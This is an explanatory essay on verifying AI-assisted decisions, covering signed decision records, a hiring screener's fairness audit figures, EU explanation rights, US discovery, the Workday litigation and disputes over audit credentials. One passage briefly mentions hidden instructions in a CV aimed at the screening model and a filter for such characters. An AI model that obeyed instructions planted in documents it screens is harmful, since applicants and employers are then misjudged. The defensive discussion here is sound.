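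The applicant normally receives only a score report. The bundle goes to an independent auditor or appeals board, which can run the checks for her. The model's weights, the detailed rubric, the prompt and the model's intermediate reasoning stay hidden from her, so she could learn that the agency applied the approved rubric to her proposal, but she couldn't read the rubric and argue that it was biased.

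She should keep her own copy of the file and its hash, because if someone at the agency altered the proposal before step 1, the altered version would still match the agency's copy.

Two other kinds of tampering would get past these checks. The cleaning happens outside the protected environment, so a dishonest employee could remove a strong paragraph there and hash what was left. To catch this, the auditor would have to clean the original file again and compare the results. If the model's scores vary, the agency could also run it several times on the same proposal and submit the least favourable bundle, unless the log holds every run.

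The report on suspicious text could help an honest job applicant whose employer accuses her of hiding instructions in her CV. The list of characters to remove includes soft hyphens and zero-width spaces, which ordinary word processors can produce. The applicant could use the report to show that the supposed attack was only a few stray soft hyphens.

In this design, the AI advises a human panel, which makes the final decision and records it separately. The bundle can prove what the model produced, but not why the panel turned the proposal down. The paper reports no prototype, trial or speed measurements, although the hardware the design would need is already on sale.

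### Testing a ratio of 0.825 against live data

Suppose a trade union obtains the employer's live selection figures for October and November. The fairness audit of the 2,000 warehouse applicants found an impact ratio of 0.825, but the live figures are worse for group B.

| | Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 264 of 800 (33%) | 0.825 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
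| Live use | 4,800 of 12,000 (40%) | 2,240 of 8,000 (28%) | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The live interval is narrower because the live data include ten times as many applicants. Chance is a poor explanation for both the gap between the groups and the difference from the audit. If the audit and the live data had the same true ratio, results this far apart would turn up only about 1% of the time.

The figures are strongest as evidence about the employer's process. The employer's published rules required a ratio of at least 0.75 in real use, and the whole interval is below that. If the employer kept using the system after seeing October's figures, it broke its own rule, and the union can show this without explaining the cause.

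The case against the audit is much weaker. The audit could have been accurate for the system and applicants it covered, and several changes could have lowered the ratio since.

**The system changed.** The new cut-off of 75 is an obvious possible cause, because it gives a ratio of 0.70 on the auditor's own sample, the same as in the live data. But it also reduces the selection rates on that sample to 30% and 21%, while the live rates are 40% and 28%. The new cut-off therefore can't fully explain the live results unless the live applicants also scored higher overall than those in the sample.

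**The applicants changed.** Suppose the employer now also uses the system for office jobs, and it selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants in both groups. If half of group A but only a fifth of group B applied for warehouse work, the overall selection rates would be 40% and 28%, although the ratio within each job would be 1.00. A change in qualifications could have a similar effect. A system that selects 75% of qualified applicants and 5% of the rest would select 28% of group B if the qualified share of that group fell from 40% to about 33%.

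**The audit sample was unrepresentative.** It came from three other employers, whose applicants may differ from this employer's. The developer may also have removed some rejected applicants before the auditor drew the sample.

The union should also check that both ratios measure the same outcome. If the audit counted everyone who cleared the cut-off and the live figures count only people invited to interview, the recruiters' choices could explain the difference.

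A few tests can separate these explanations:

| Test | Result to look for | What it would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the audit's 2,000 applications on the live system, with the cut-off at 70 | Decisions differ from July's | A change in the model, prompt or another part |
| Recalculate the live ratio from recorded scores, with the cut-off at 70 | The ratio rises to about 0.825 | The new cut-off |
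| Calculate the live ratio for each job separately | The ratios are much closer to 1 | The mix of jobs |
| Draw a new random sample from the three employers' complete records | The ratio is well below 0.825 | The original sample |

The second test needs only arithmetic if the employer has kept decision records, because every record contains a score. Only the last result would suggest that the audit itself was unsound, and even then the developer may have deceived the auditor.

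The applicant who scored 72 still needs her own record to show that bias caused her rejection. The employer rejected 5,760 people from group B. If it had selected group B at group A's rate, it would have selected 960 more of them, so even if bias explained the entire gap, it would account for one in six of those rejections.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

An applicant in the EU can start with Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives her a right to her personal data and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

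A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her credit too low. When she asked why, D&B gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, but refused to explain further, citing trade secrets.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles D&B had actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that D&B could meet this requirement by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

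For the rejected job applicant, that explanation might read, "You scored 72 and needed 75. Six more months of warehouse experience would have raised your score to 76." A decision record full of hashes doesn't meet this standard by itself, but a regulator can use it to check the explanation by rerunning the recorded system with six more months of experience and seeing whether the score is 76.

A company that calls the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars EU countries from exempting trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austrian law did. The developer of the screening system could therefore have to show its prompt to a regulator even if the applicant never sees it.

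Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision only if software made it alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects. They can then give their side, challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene. An employer might avoid these obligations by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. The same court held earlier, in *SCHUFA* (2023), that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

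These rights may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments to laws including the GDPR, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the original proposal would weaken workers' data rights, according to Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their employment rights.

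The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including recruitment software, when the decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so she can still ask for an explanation if a recruiter was involved. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

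The applicant can't make practical use of Article 86 yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Article 86 kept its original date, but the European Commission explained in a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that it would have no practical effect during the delay, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The Commission was discussing its proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections.

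Some applicants may wait even longer. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, the Act will cover systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. An employer that kept version 3.1.1 unchanged could still be outside the rules in 2029. If it claimed to have changed nothing important, its old system manifests would be good evidence of whether that was true.

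*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that a person first ask for an explanation under Article 86, then complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if the answer suggests that someone broke the rules. BEUC also wants deployers who refuse to explain to give written reasons within a short deadline. Separately, the amended Act will let equality bodies obtain relevant documents through the market surveillance authority in machine-readable form, a requirement that an audit credential would fit well.

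### Discovery in the United States

An American applicant has no general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR. If she sues, though, her lawyers can use discovery to demand relevant documents and data from the other side, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. A judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, often to lawyers and outside experts.

Discovery can uncover evidence that no transparency log contains. If the developer had hidden two earlier audits with ratios of 0.61 and 0.70, her lawyers could ask for every fairness test it had commissioned. The developer might reply that its lawyers ordered those tests to prepare legal advice, which could make them privileged. The judge would have to decide whether the tests were ordered for that purpose.

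The best-known American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant accuses Workday's screening software of discrimination. He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

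On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, and each has to show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday replies that there is no evidence it scored them. It also says that each employer chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them, and that Workday made none of the hiring decisions.

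Decision records would have settled much of this argument early by showing, for each applicant, whether the software had produced a score, which feature produced it and how the employer had configured it. The records might have helped Workday by excluding people its AI never scored, or helped the applicants by showing that hundreds of employers had used the same settings. The filings concern who may sue together, so a ruling on them won't decide whether the software discriminates.

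### What a signature proves in court

Once the parties have the evidence, they may argue about whether it is genuine. A digital signature helps resolve this, and both EU and American law have rules for it.

Under Article 35 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, a court can't reject an electronic seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or isn't a qualified seal. A qualified seal also gets a legal presumption that the data are intact and came from the named organisation. Anyone who disputes either point has to produce evidence, such as proof that a thief had the key. The example auditor's ordinary signature would be admissible but wouldn't get the presumption, so the party relying on it might need an expert to explain why the court should accept it.

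In the US, two of the Federal Rules of Evidence let a party establish that electronic records are genuine without bringing a witness to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as the employer's decision records. A qualified person certifies in writing that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of files, and the qualified person usually certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object. The credential's signature alone doesn't satisfy either rule, because both require a qualified person's certification.

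These rules establish where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it. A sealed credential can lead a European court to presume that the auditor reported 0.825, but not that 0.825 was correct. "Accurate results" in Rule 902(13) has a similarly narrow meaning, so the employer's software accurately recorded a score of 72 even if the model should have given her 90.

An American judge may also exclude a genuine audit. If the employer offers it to prove that the system is fair, the applicant's lawyers can object that it is hearsay, a statement by someone who isn't in court to answer questions. The auditor may then have to testify and explain how it chose the sample.

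### Counter-statements, corrections and complaints

Most disputes over an audit will never reach a court. The trade union can begin by publishing a counter-statement, a signed credential about the original credential. Leaving out the `@context` and `proof` fields, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "CounterStatement"],
  "issuer": "did:web:union.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-03T00:00:00Z",
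  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "urn:uuid:6f1c2a9e-3b57-4d80-9c14-7a2e5d0b8f63",
    "disputedValue": 0.825,
    "observedValue": 0.70,
    "observedInterval95": [0.67, 0.73],
    "observedPeriod": "2026-10-01/2026-11-30",
    "dataSource": "Employer's selection figures, all jobs",
    "notAlleged": "Any error in the auditor's arithmetic",
    "request": "Rerun the audit sample on the live system"
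  }
}
```

The `notAlleged` field keeps a disagreement about scope from turning into an accusation of fraud. The union should enter the counter-statement in the same transparency log as the audit, so that anyone who looks up the credential's identifier finds both. If the counter-statement appeared only on the auditor's website, the auditor could remove it.

A signature doesn't prove that a counter-statement is correct, just as it doesn't prove that an audit is. A competitor could publish 50 signed counter-statements to cast doubt on the screening system. The log service could require each one to include a named issuer, the specific claim in dispute and a hash of the supporting data, without judging who is right.

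The auditor then has to answer. While it investigates, it can suspend the credential or attach a message such as "disputed", which the standard status list also allows. If it made a mistake, it should issue a corrected credential that links to the old one and gives the reason, and revoke the old one if it could mislead readers. If the audit was accurate but the employer is using it for jobs it didn't cover, the auditor can publish a clarification and leave the credential valid. The original should stay in the log in every case, because the applicant may need to prove what the employer was relying on in October.

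If the auditor ignores the union, the union can complain to the auditor's accreditor, if there is one. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditors to have a procedure for complaints about the firms they accredit. ISO calls the union's challenge a "complaint" and uses "appeal" for a firm's request that the accreditor reconsider a decision about that firm. Accreditors often want to see that the complainant has tried the auditor first.

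The accreditor can inspect the auditor's files, including the encrypted test records, and find out how the auditor drew the sample. If the work was poor, the accreditor can suspend the auditor's accreditation. It can't order the employer to reconsider the applicant or pay her compensation. She has to pursue those separately with the employer, a regulator or a court, and the deadlines for doing so may keep running while the accreditor investigates.

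### Who benefits from better evidence

One objection is that this mainly helps people who already have lawyers and statisticians. The rejected applicant can't check a processor's signed report, and hiring someone who can might cost more than the job would have paid in its first month. The woman in the D&B case, a dispute over a phone contract, won an Austrian court decision in October 2019 but waited more than five years for the EU ruling on how to enforce it.

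The employer also holds most of the useful data. Suppose the union had asked for volunteers instead, and 100 people from each group reported their results. If those results matched the true selection rates exactly, with 40 and 28 selected, the ratio would again be 0.70, but the 95% interval would run from 0.47 to 1.04. The employer could plausibly blame chance, or point out that people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer.

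Credentials could make the applicant's position worse. An employer facing a complaint can produce an audit with a valid signature from an accredited firm, and a busy judge or regulator may accept the signature as an answer to the complaint. The developer can then blame the employer's settings while the employer points to the developer's audit. Companies might buy audits mainly to defend themselves against complaints, and they would then have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

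An applicant acting alone is still at a disadvantage, as the objection says, but these records would improve on her position today. Without them, she faces the employer's lawyers and data with only a PDF with a logo on it. A volunteer at an advice centre could use a signed decision record showing that she scored 72 against a cut-off of 75. A union, equality body or journalist has to check the screening system only once to help everyone it rejected.

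The risk that employers will use a credential as a shield against complaints is more serious, and better cryptography won't reduce it. Regulators and courts could reduce it by giving an audit credential no weight in answering a complaint unless the employer gives the complainant's representative the decision record, the system manifest and confidential access to the test records. An employer with a sound audit would lose little, and the applicant's representative could see at once that the auditor had tested a cut-off of 70.
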